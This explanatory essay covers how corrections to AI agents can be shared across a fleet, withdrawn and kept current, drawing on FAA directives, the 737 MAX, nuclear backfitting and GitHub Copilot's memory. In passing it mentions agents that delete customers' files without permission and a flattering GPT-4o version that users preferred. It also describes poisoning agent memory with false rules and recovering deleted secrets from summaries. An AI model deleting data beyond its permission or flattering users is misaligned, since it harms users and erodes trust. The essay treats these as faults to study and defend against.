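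Bert Dunn's advice about the emergency pumps could have protected every reactor Babcock & Wilcox had designed. Letting some plants follow the old guidance for the sake of variety would only have left those plants in danger.

The same is true of an agent that deletes customers' files without permission. Once a company understands the fault, it has little to learn from agents that still have it, so it should aim to fix every agent. But it still has to check the fix, since the file that crashed 8.5 million computers was itself a security update.

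## Deciding whether a local fault concerns the whole fleet

Before a company fixes every agent, it has to decide whether the other agents have the fault. Aviation regulators face the same problem when a mechanic finds a cracked part. The crack may come from one airplane's hard landing or from a design that thousands of airplanes share.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a fault in one aircraft concerns others. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA orders a fix when an unsafe condition exists in one product and is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A type design consists of the drawings, specifications and manufacturing processes that define an approved model. NASA's reviewers could accept a lesson without knowing which other projects it fitted, but the FAA has to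 judge whether the condition is likely in airplanes that nobody has inspected yet.

### From one report to a directive

The FAA receives far more reports than it can act on. Under the procedure in force in 2018, the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2012), staff used hazard criteria for each product to pick out reports that might matter. Engineers could then estimate the risk to the fleet. In simplified form, the expected number of accidents is

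*A* = *Ufc*,

where *U* is the number of flights the fleet will make, *f* is the chance of the fault occurring on a flight, and *c* is the chance that the fault then causes an accident. The value of *c* often depends on how pilots respond.

A panel of FAA staff, the Corrective Action Review Board, decides whether the condition is unsafe and how urgently it needs a fix. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the board also considers matters outside the calculation, such as lessons from past accidents. Only the head of the FAA can ground an airplane, and the National Academies note that this person has wide discretion.

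If the FAA decides to order a fix, an engineer starts the process by preparing a worksheet, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The FAA can publish a proposed rule and ask for comments or, in urgent cases, adopt the rule immediately and take comments afterwards. Operators break the law every time they fly an airplane that does not comply with the resulting airworthiness directive.

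A directive applies even if the owner has altered the part. If the alteration prevents the fix, the owner has to ask the FAA to approve an alternative. Anyone else may also propose a different fix or a later deadline. The proposal normally goes to the FAA inspector who oversees the operator, and the inspector can add comments before sending it to the manager of the office responsible for the directive. The alternative has to provide an acceptable level of safety, and the operator can't use it until the manager approves it. The office can also tell other operators about alternatives it has approved.

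An owner who thinks their airplane is different from the others therefore has to show why. Users of AI agents rarely get that chance, because they may not know that a shared rule exists or whom to ask for an exception.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, a faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the airplane and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had removed references to it from the flight manual with the FAA's approval.

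On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive for every 737-8 and 737-9. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), contains the required finding that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other airplanes of the same type design. The finding was correct because the airplanes shared the software and any of them could have a faulty sensor.

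The directive gave operators three days to add instructions to their flight manuals, at an estimated cost of $85 for each of the 45 airplanes registered in the United States, but did not change the software. If the nose moved down by itself and certain warnings appeared, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer (uncontrolled movement of the horizontal part of the tail). The FAA called this an interim action.

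The FAA removed the name MCAS from a draft of the directive because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. She said the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the FAA should have required training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, so secrecy alone can't explain what happened later.

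On December 3, almost four weeks after issuing the directive, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 airplanes. The estimate assumed that pilots would have the new instructions and that 99 out of 100 would respond correctly.

Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

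The FAA expected the software to be fixed by July 2019, not left alone for 30 years. A rough calculation shows why waiting might have seemed tolerable. If all 4,800 airplanes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 airplane-years. About 350 airplanes flying for seven months would add up to roughly 200 airplane-years, giving about a 2% chance of a crash before the fix.

But the predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots who respond incorrectly. If that share were one in two instead of one in a hundred, the same calculation would predict about one crash before July. No one had good evidence for either figure.

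In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off", even though the FAA had issued its directive because the same condition was likely in other airplanes. Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX airplanes, bringing the fleet to 387. On March 10, one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew had switched off the stabilizer's motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer by hand. After power returned to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

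The FAA grounded the fleet on March 13. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues that investigations and reviews identified as having contributed to the two accidents. The FAA replaced the 2018 directive with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, which required new flight control software, new stabilizer wiring, a sensor test and revised crew instructions.

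In 2018 the FAA correctly identified which airplanes had the fault but overestimated how many crews could carry out the remedy. A correction to an agent can fail in the same way. Every agent in a fleet may fail to check whether totals include tax, but adding tax to every total would be the wrong remedy.

### What changed in the FAA's method

The National Academies' review found that the FAA's method had no proper way to assess crew reliability and did little to quantify uncertainty. The FAA also had only one recognized expert in the method. The panel could not examine the December 2018 estimate in detail because the FAA declined to discuss it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

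The FAA has since revised some of its guidance. Its current procedure, *Order 8110.107B Chg 1*, addresses uncertainty in risk calculations. In 2025, the agency also released a new draft of its risk handbook for public comment, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

In a newer case, FAA staff agreed about a fault but disagreed about the remedy. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes two bird strikes on Southwest Airlines 737 MAX flights in 2023. Each strike triggered a device that protects the engine from vibration, but the device also let oil into the air supply, which filled the cabin or cockpit with smoke.

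One FAA team wanted every 737 MAX operator to change its takeoff procedures until the manufacturers had a permanent fix. Another team, which made the final decision, thought the change could increase pilots' workload and create new dangers. It required a fix to the system but didn't change the takeoff procedures. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the second team had not addressed all the concerns of the FAA's accident investigators. No one had reported another activation by January 2026, so the outcome doesn't show which team was right.

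Some Airbus airplanes, including 197 at US airlines, have the same device on their engines. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, therefore asked regulators to find out whether related engines posed similar risks. For this fault, the type of engine may matter more than the type of airplane.

### The nuclear backfit rule

The FAA's test is for unsafe conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has to decide when to improve plants that are already safe enough. Its rule, *Backfitting* in the eCFR, defines a backfit as a change to an existing plant's equipment, design, procedures or organization that results from a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one.

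Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection of public health and safety or national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. Its analysis can cover the risk to the public and workers, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, whether added complexity would affect safety, and whether differences in the type, design or age of plants make the change less relevant or practical.

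The NRC does not have to meet this standard if a change is necessary to comply with existing requirements or to provide adequate protection, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it whatever the cost. It must document its reasons, but can do so afterwards in an emergency. When several changes would provide adequate protection, the plant's owner can usually choose among them, much as an airline can propose an alternative to a directive.

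The NRC says this process brings discipline and predictability and makes good use of resources. Critics say it blocks useful fixes. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the original 1985 rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it could have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a clearer version in 1988, which the court upheld.

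The dispute returned after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011. NRC staff proposed filters for the emergency vents of about 30 US reactors with similar containment designs, to reduce the radioactive material that would escape if operators had to release pressure. The benefits the staff could price did not cover the cost, but the staff argued that others, such as an extra layer of protection, still justified the filters. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013 but abandoned the proposed filter requirement in 2015.

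Plant owners have complained that NRC staff use the exceptions to avoid analyzing costs. In 2016 the agency's executive director overturned a backfit that staff had imposed on the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, because it did not qualify for the compliance exception.

People are bound to dispute any figures on whether the rule has blocked worthwhile fixes, because those figures depend largely on how much protection against very rare accidents is worth. But the distinction between dangerous faults and optional improvements would be useful for agents too. A company could require evidence of a substantial benefit before changing how every agent formats invoices, but act at once if agents are deleting customers' files. Without such an exception, users would remain exposed to dangerous faults while the company collected evidence.

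### An illustrative rule for sharing

The earlier formula treated the chance that a correction holds in a later task as a single number. It is more useful to divide it in two. Let *p* now be the chance that the correction is right at its source, and let *s* be the share of other uses in which it holds if it is. The chance that it holds in a randomly chosen later use is then *ps*. With *b* as the gain when it holds and *h* as the harm when it doesn't, sharing pays on average, as before, when

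*ps* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

This is an illustration, not a tested policy.

Suppose an agent turns the clerk's remark into a rule to add tax to totals exported from accounting programs. The clerk is very probably right, so *p* = 0.95, but the rule holds for only 60% of other uses, so *s* = 0.6. The product is 0.57. The company should share the rule if a wrong total does as much harm as a right one does good, since the threshold is then 0.5, but not if a wrong total does four times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 0.8.

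Narrowing the rule's scope can reverse that decision. Suppose 1,000 later uses involve exported totals, and 600 of them involve the accounting program the clerk uses. If the clerk is right, the rule holds in 90% of those 600, so *ps* rises to 0.855. The table shows total expected gain minus total expected harm.

| Scope | Uses | *ps* | Total if *h* = *b* | Total if *h* = 4*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
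| All accounting programs | 1,000 | 0.57 | +140*b* | −1,150*b* |
| The clerk's program only | 600 | 0.855 | +426*b* | +165*b* |

The narrower rule misses 60 uses in which it would have helped, but it avoids enough errors to do better in both cases. Narrowing a rule can't raise *ps* above *p*, because *s* can't exceed 1. If a wrong total did 19 times as much harm as a right one did good, the threshold would be 0.95, and even a perfect scope would not make the rule worth sharing. The company would first need better evidence that the clerk was right.

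Fleet size multiplies the total but does not change whether it is positive or negative. With a thousand times as many uses, the gain of 140*b* becomes 140,000*b* and the loss of 1,150*b* becomes 1,150,000*b*. This assumes that simultaneous failures do no extra harm.

A larger fleet also makes it worth spending more to find out where a correction holds. Suppose *h* = 4*b* and the company thinks *s* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the company shouldn't share the rule yet. If it investigates first, it has an even chance of finding that *s* is 0.9, and sharing would then gain 0.275*b* per use. The investigation is therefore worth about 0.14*b* per use before subtracting its cost, or 138*b* for 1,000 uses and 138,000*b* for a million. An investigation that costs 1,000*b* is worthwhile only for the larger fleet.

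This rule only compares sharing a correction with not sharing it. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA had good reason to require new flight manual pages, which cost $85 per airplane and could help at least some crews. But it also had to decide whether the airplanes should keep flying until Boeing fixed the software. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its agents likewise has to consider stopping them from doing the task.

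### What makes two agents alike

An airplane has an approved type design, but an agent combines parts from several sources. Two agents may use the same model with different tools, or the same tools under different laws. The cause of the fault determines which of these similarities matters.

| What agents share | Example of a correction | Agents it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model reads amounts in parentheses as positive, although accountants use them for negative amounts | Those using that version of the model |
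| Tools | The accounting program exports totals without tax | Those using the same export, whatever their model |
| Data | One supplier prints its totals without tax | Those reading that supplier's invoices |
| Employer | Orders above 500 need a signature | Those working for that firm |
| Law | Invoices must show tax separately | Those handling invoices under that country's law |

The clerk's remark that a total omits tax could belong in several of these rows. The model may have missed a line, the program may have dropped it, or the supplier may never have printed it. A company can find out by changing one thing at a time, such as giving the same invoice to a different model, then giving the original model an invoice from another supplier. If the fault disappears only when the supplier changes, the correction should probably apply only to that supplier's invoices.

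Some faults occur only when several causes combine, as in the loss of Ariane 5. For example, an agent's model may misread amounts only when a particular program exports them in parentheses. The correction should then go only to agents that have both that model and that program.

Agents can also match in all five respects and still need different corrections, because their users may want different things. In the hospital experiment by Yang and colleagues, users shared a model, a tool and a database but meant different things by "last year". Corrections about meaning or taste therefore need a separate check with the later user.

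These similarities also change at different speeds. A new version of the model may no longer misread amounts in parentheses, and a correction that reverses their sign would then introduce an error. A new model would not affect a firm's signature rule, but a new finance director might change it. A tax rule may change on a date the government announces months ahead. The company needs to record which similarity each correction depends on, so it knows which changes should prompt a review.

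Many firms also customize their agents with their own instructions and memories. For a serious fault, the provider could follow the FAA's approach, applying the fix to customized agents too and letting firms request an alternative. Suppose some agents delete customers' records, and the provider stops all agents from deleting files. A firm whose agent must clear temporary files could ask to let it keep deleting files in one folder that holds only those. If the provider approves, it could offer the same arrangement to other firms with the same need.

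## Checking, releasing and withdrawing a shared correction

Once a company knows which agents a correction suits, it still has to check the correction, release it, watch the results and perhaps withdraw it. GitHub, which hosts software projects in storage areas called repositories, built a shared memory for its Copilot coding agents that handles several of these steps. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (January 2026) explains the design.

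### GitHub Copilot's shared memory

GitHub Copilot's agents write code, review it and help developers at the command line. When an agent discovers something likely to matter later, it can save a memory with a subject, a fact, a reason for remembering it and citations to the supporting code. In GitHub's example, a developer changes the same version number in three files at once. The reviewing agent saves the fact that the three numbers must match and cites the line in each file. If a colleague later updates only one file, Copilot can point out the other two.

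Each new session loads the repository's most recent memories. Before using a memory, the agent is told to check the cited lines of code, which takes only a few quick reads. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version. If the memory is correct and useful, the agent should save it again, which renews its date. GitHub considered running a separate service to tidy the memories in the background, but this would have been complicated and expensive, and agents would still have had to deal with later changes to the code.

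Copilot creates memories only from the activity of contributors with write permission, and agents can use them only in the same repository. A stranger can't add a memory directly, but if a contributor asks Copilot to review a stranger's code, the agent may still learn something from it, just as a clerk's agent could pick up a false rule from a supplier's invoice.

GitHub tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every case, the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. GitHub doesn't say how many cases it tested, and these citations were easy to refute. An attacker with write permission could cite real code that seems to support a misleading rule.

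GitHub also ran A/B tests with developers. They merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memories and 83% when it did not. With memories, positive feedback on the review agent's comments rose from 75% to 77%. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. However, agents can create these memories without explicit instruction from a user, so the results don't show how much users' corrections contributed.

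### What a citation can confirm

Copilot's check works because the memory describes code, which the agent can read when it uses the memory. If a developer changes how the project names its log files, the next agent can see the change in the code even if nobody has updated the memory.

Even when the code matches an agent's memory, it confirms only part of that memory. If an agent inferred from one developer's edit that three files must have the same version number, finding matching numbers shows only that the files agree today. An agent may also find the same logging method in 40 files and conclude that the team prefers it, when the team is trying to get rid of it.

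The agent could cite the lines of the invoice as evidence for the clerk's remark about tax. It could check the signature rule against the firm's written policy, if there is one. If the rule is only a habit in the accounts department, the agent can cite only the clerk's words, as with the preference for one-line answers. Rereading those words confirms that the clerk said them, but not that they still apply or apply to anyone else.

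Copilot treats personal preferences separately for this reason. GitHub added them in May 2026, and *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) gives examples such as tone and the style of notes describing a change. These preferences carry over between a user's repositories without affecting colleagues. According to GitHub's documentation, the citation for a preference may include a direct quotation from the user, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. The review agent does not use personal preferences, which is sensible because its comments concern work that other people will share.

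Copilot also has to decide whether a memory will be visible only to the user or to all contributors. When it asks for permission to store one, the prompt now shows which it will be, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). This lets the user notice when a personal preference is about to become a rule for the project.

An agent with many memories may not check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models that had six inherited memories and could inspect only a limited number of sources. The models often obeyed a restriction that a later record had withdrawn, even though they could have followed a link to the evidence. Rules for choosing which memories to check made their decisions accurate again. An operator could, for example, require an agent to check any memory that would let it spend money or delete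 something.

### Releasing to part of the fleet

When an agent can't check a correction against a document or code, the company can still observe the correction's effects through a staged release, which gives a change to a small part of the fleet first and extends it only if the results are good. GitHub introduced Copilot's memory feature this way. Users initially had to opt in, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the wider release in March.

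Suppose a correction does harm in a fraction *q* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent uses all pass without harm is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest harm rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 uses without harm, the company can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 1%. It needs about 3,000 uses without harm to lower that limit to 0.1%.

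The earlier formula gives the limit on the harm rate. If a wrong application does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is 5%, and about 60 clean uses are enough. If it does 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1%, and the company needs about 300 clean uses. This assumes that every harmless use brings the full benefit.

The figure of 1% is also fragile, because it depends on the uses being independent and on somebody noticing every harm.

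| Result of 300 uses | Upper limit on the harm rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No harm, all uses independent | 1.0% |
| One harmful use | 1.6% |
| No harm reported, but people notice only half of all harm | 2.0% |
| No harm at 10 firms with 30 uses each, where all uses at a firm turn out alike | 26% |

The last row matters most for a rule like the clerk's. If a firm requires signatures above 500, all 30 of its orders will fit the rule, so the company has 10 independent observations instead of 300. The 26% limit is then on the share of firms where the rule is wrong.

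These figures cover only the conditions the company tried. If all 10 firms are in one country, their results are weak evidence about firms under another country's tax law. Starting with firms very like the clerk's would probably cause few errors, but it would not show the company where the rule stops holding. The company would learn more from firms that differ in size, country and software. Volunteers may also be unusual, since people who sign up for early releases are often more experienced and more forgiving.

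Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers almost immediately, so even a short trial on a few customers' machines would have exposed it. A wrong tax rule might go unnoticed until an accountant closes the quarter's books. And a trial can reveal only what the company measures, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

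To measure a benefit, the company also needs a control group without the correction. If the success rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference as large as GitHub's for merged pull requests, 83% against 90%, takes about 370 tasks per group. Its difference in feedback on reviews, 75% against 77%, takes about 7,200. GitHub was testing its whole memory. A single correction usually affects far fewer tasks and changes the average much less, so a company can't run a separate A/B test for each one. It could test corrections in batches, and save individual tests for those that could do serious harm or would reach many users.

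### When test groups share a memory

An A/B test of a change can be misleading if agents in both groups use the same memory. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (tianpan.co) describes how agents running one version save notes that agents running the other later retrieve. These notes carry some of the change's effects into the control group, so that group no longer shows how agents behave without the change.

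Suppose a new rule raises the error rate by 10 percentage points, and agents that follow it save notes containing it. If agents in the control group read those notes and apply the rule in 40% of their tasks, their error rate rises by 4 points. The test then shows a difference of only 6 points, so the company underestimates the harm. It would underestimate a benefit in the same way.

The results may change again after full release. During the test, agents with the new rule also read notes from agents without it, which may have helped them recover from the rule's mistakes. Those notes become rarer once every agent has the rule. In tianpan.co's illustration, a new version improves task completion by four points in the test, but the gain fades within two weeks of full release.

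Sharing can also make effects look larger than they are. tianpan.co cites tests at eBay that overestimated effects by 100% because both groups competed for the same buyers, and tests of fees at Airbnb that overestimated them by 32.6%. These tests did not involve agents' memory, but they show that a comparison can be badly wrong when one group's behavior changes the conditions for the other.

The main remedy is to give each group its own memory during the test. Each group then has less experience to draw on, and afterwards the company has to decide which memories to keep. If colleagues share a memory, the company also has to assign users to groups by team instead of individually, which leaves it with fewer independent observations. It can also record which group wrote each memory and count how often an agent retrieves one from the other group. GitHub's comparison was less exposed to this problem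 because the agents in its control group had no memories to read.

After the full release, a company can continue part of the test by withholding the correction from a small, randomly chosen group of agents. If results later get worse only among agents that have the correction, it may be out of date, but if they get worse in both groups, the cause is probably something else. It would be wrong to withhold a correction that prevents serious harm, because the users left without it would bear the risk.

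### Entries that go out of date

Copilot deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, though the period may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses the entry. NASA, by contrast, kept its lessons indefinitely without reviewing them. Automatic deletion keeps the store small, but how often agents use a rule is a poor guide to whether it is still right. A rule for the annual accounts would be deleted long before the next year's accounts, and a rule used only on the last day of each month could expire before the end of a 31-day month. An outdated preference could survive for years if Copilot kept approving it.

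Keeping outdated entries can be worse than having no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents choosing tools for a series of tasks. Each of the 50 runs had 160 tasks, and during one 40-task phase, the previously correct tool became wrong. In that phase, an agent that only added memories succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory and 95% for an agent that retired contradicted entries.

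These agents followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, so the figures show what happens if an agent trusts whatever it retrieves. The system that retired entries, TEPA, counts how often each entry has succeeded (*s*) and failed (*f*). After at least five observations, it retires an entry if

(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) < 0.3.

This test alone would be slow to retire an established rule, since an entry with 10 successes would need 25 failures. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if it has at least three recent uses and fewer than 34% of them succeeded. It stops retrieving retired entries but keeps them in an archive, so that people can inspect them and the system can restore them if conditions change back.

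Simply replacing old entries with new ones did no better than keeping everything, at 21%. In that version, the agent saved a new entry only after a success, so when the old tool stopped working, it kept failing with that tool and never learned what to save instead. An agent that learns only from successful tasks could get stuck with an outdated correction in the same way.

TEPA also has to detect when two entries concern the same question. In a test that mislabeled 20% of the subjects, its success rate fell from 95% to 78%. The conflict between "signature limit: 500" and "signature limit: 1,000" is easy to spot, but it is harder to tell that "the finance director now approves all orders" may replace both.

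Retiring entries was less useful for preferences. In a test where users changed their minds, an agent that kept everything succeeded 14% of the time in the reversal phase, while one with no memory succeeded 84% of the time. The best version of TEPA also tried out new preferences before adopting them, but over the whole test it did no better than the agent with no memory. It avoided being harmed by outdated preferences but gained nothing measurable from remembering current ones.

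A separate test did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58% correctly when the memory kept everything and 89% when the memory retired old facts. Simple replacement also reached 89%, because the new facts arrived directly in this test. On harder versions, retiring old facts did worse than keeping everything, scoring 4% against 8% when a question required several facts and 0% against 35% when the histories were very long.

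An outdated fact can mislead a model even when the current one is also provided. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements that included the current answer. The models answered every question correctly when the other statements were unrelated. Replacing one of these unrelated statements with the outdated answer reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B, so newer models may resist outdated facts better. All 50 new mistakes repeated the outdated answer.

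*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that when agents retrieved old and new values together, they sometimes averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one, partly because they had no dates for the values. It provisionally recommends memory that overwrites old values for facts that change, such as addresses and schedules.

Letting a model overwrite stored facts has its own risks. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a method in which a model checks the five stored facts closest to each new one and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. The model also deleted unaffected facts about other people or things, and for 13% of facts the memory returned no version at all. In another case, a model added facts from its own training to the store, including a team that the cyclist Sagan joined after the period in question. Answers based on its memories were right 61% of the time, compared with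 83% for memories written by a smaller model.

Repeated rewriting can also damage lessons that started out correct. Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty* reports that after GPT-5.4 turned correct puzzle solutions into general lessons and kept revising them, it failed on 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without any memory. Agents that kept or deleted the original records without summarizing them did at least as well as every system that rewrote them. This favors marking an outdated correction as retired, with its wording intact, over asking a model to keep the whole store up to date.

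### Withdrawing a correction and its copies

Suppose the company finds that its rule for adding tax to exported totals is wrong. It first has to make sure that agents stop using the entry, and telling them to forget it may not be enough. According to *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, a guide for Microsoft's code editor, asking Copilot to forget a memory stored on GitHub only votes it down. To remove a shared fact permanently, an administrator has to delete it in the repository's settings. An administrator can also switch off memory for the whole repository. Copilot then stops reading and saving shared facts but doesn't delete the existing ones, so they could presumably return if someone switches memory back on before they expire.

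Deleting a false memory doesn't remove the code that agents wrote because of it. If a false memory about log files led Copilot to write 10 files in the wrong format, another agent could later find those files, infer the same rule and cite them as evidence. The mistaken rule would then pass the check against the code.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how agents write new memories from old ones, so a summary can contain a detail from an earlier summary. On a set of long conversations, a model produced 967 such memories from 2,795 messages. Deleted text can also survive in backups, index files and unused parts of a database. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. These hidden copies matter if the text was secret, but for a wrong correction it is more urgent to remove the copies that agents can still retrieve.

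In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could still reveal deleted information that remained in a summary. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an invented secret, copied it into a summary and deleted the original message. A single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of cases in one test and 64% in another, while agents that had never seen the secret did not recover it in any case. In another experiment, three models had only separate pieces of the secret and a rule for combining them, and they reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

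The agent can also save the information again when it answers a question. Among cases where Qwen had recovered the secret, it repeated the secret in a new session 64 of 76 times if it had not saved its answer, and 76 of 76 times if it had. A filter that blocked the exact wording prevented the new copy but did not affect the summary.

Removing every summary based on the deleted message, or rebuilding those summaries from the remaining messages, reduced recovery to zero. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that deleting only the original record did no more to remove the copy in the summary than doing nothing. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, and replacing the passage with a note saying it had been removed all worked, so knowing where the copies are matters more than the technique used to remove them.

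Current memory systems usually don't trace which summaries, saved results and procedures depend on a given source or tool. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, by deleting or correcting a source or changing a tool. Agents could still use between 70% and 94% of the affected items afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues' own system first withdraws everything derived from the faulty source. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, tests the results and returns only those that pass. This leaves no faulty items in use but removes many useful ones. In a test with software tools, the system restored 45% of the candidates for repair after a correction and 22% after a deletion. With records of long tasks, it restored 33% after a correction and 5% after a deletion. Repair is easier after a correction because the correction supplies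 a replacement for the faulty source.

Withdrawing everything before replacements are ready makes sense when a fault is dangerous. For a minor fault, such as a wrong date format, the company may prefer to keep related procedures working until it can replace them.

A memory supported by several sources can remain after one is withdrawn. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a system that lists the conversations supporting each fact. When someone deletes a conversation, the system removes it from those lists and drops any fact that has no support left. It withholds affected summaries until it has rewritten them. If five people had each corrected "UK" to "United Kingdom", the rule would survive the withdrawal of one person's correction, even if the other four had only repeated that person.

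All these methods depend on complete records of what came from what. If an agent reads a rule and later writes a similar one in different words, there may be no record linking the two. *Always-On Agents*, which covers 435 works, calls rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of stored information.

Team Memory, which the Chinese technology company Tencent released as a test version in August 2026, controls sharing more carefully than withdrawal. New items are private by default, and the owner can share them with the team, with selected people and roles, or with a particular agent. Users review skills before sharing them. But Kerner reports that Tencent's documentation describes no procedure for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for deciding between two agents' conflicting memories.

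*TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*, a Tencent announcement published by AAP, adds that each item can have an owner, version, status and usage history. The usage history would be a good starting point for withdrawing a wrong fact, because the team could list the tasks in which agents retrieved it. For the tax rule, repairing those tasks could mean correcting totals in accounts that a firm has already sent to its bank.

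If the company has also trained a model on sessions in which agents followed the rule, it has to return to earlier weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or retrain without those sessions. To exclude them, it needs a record of which sessions used the rule.
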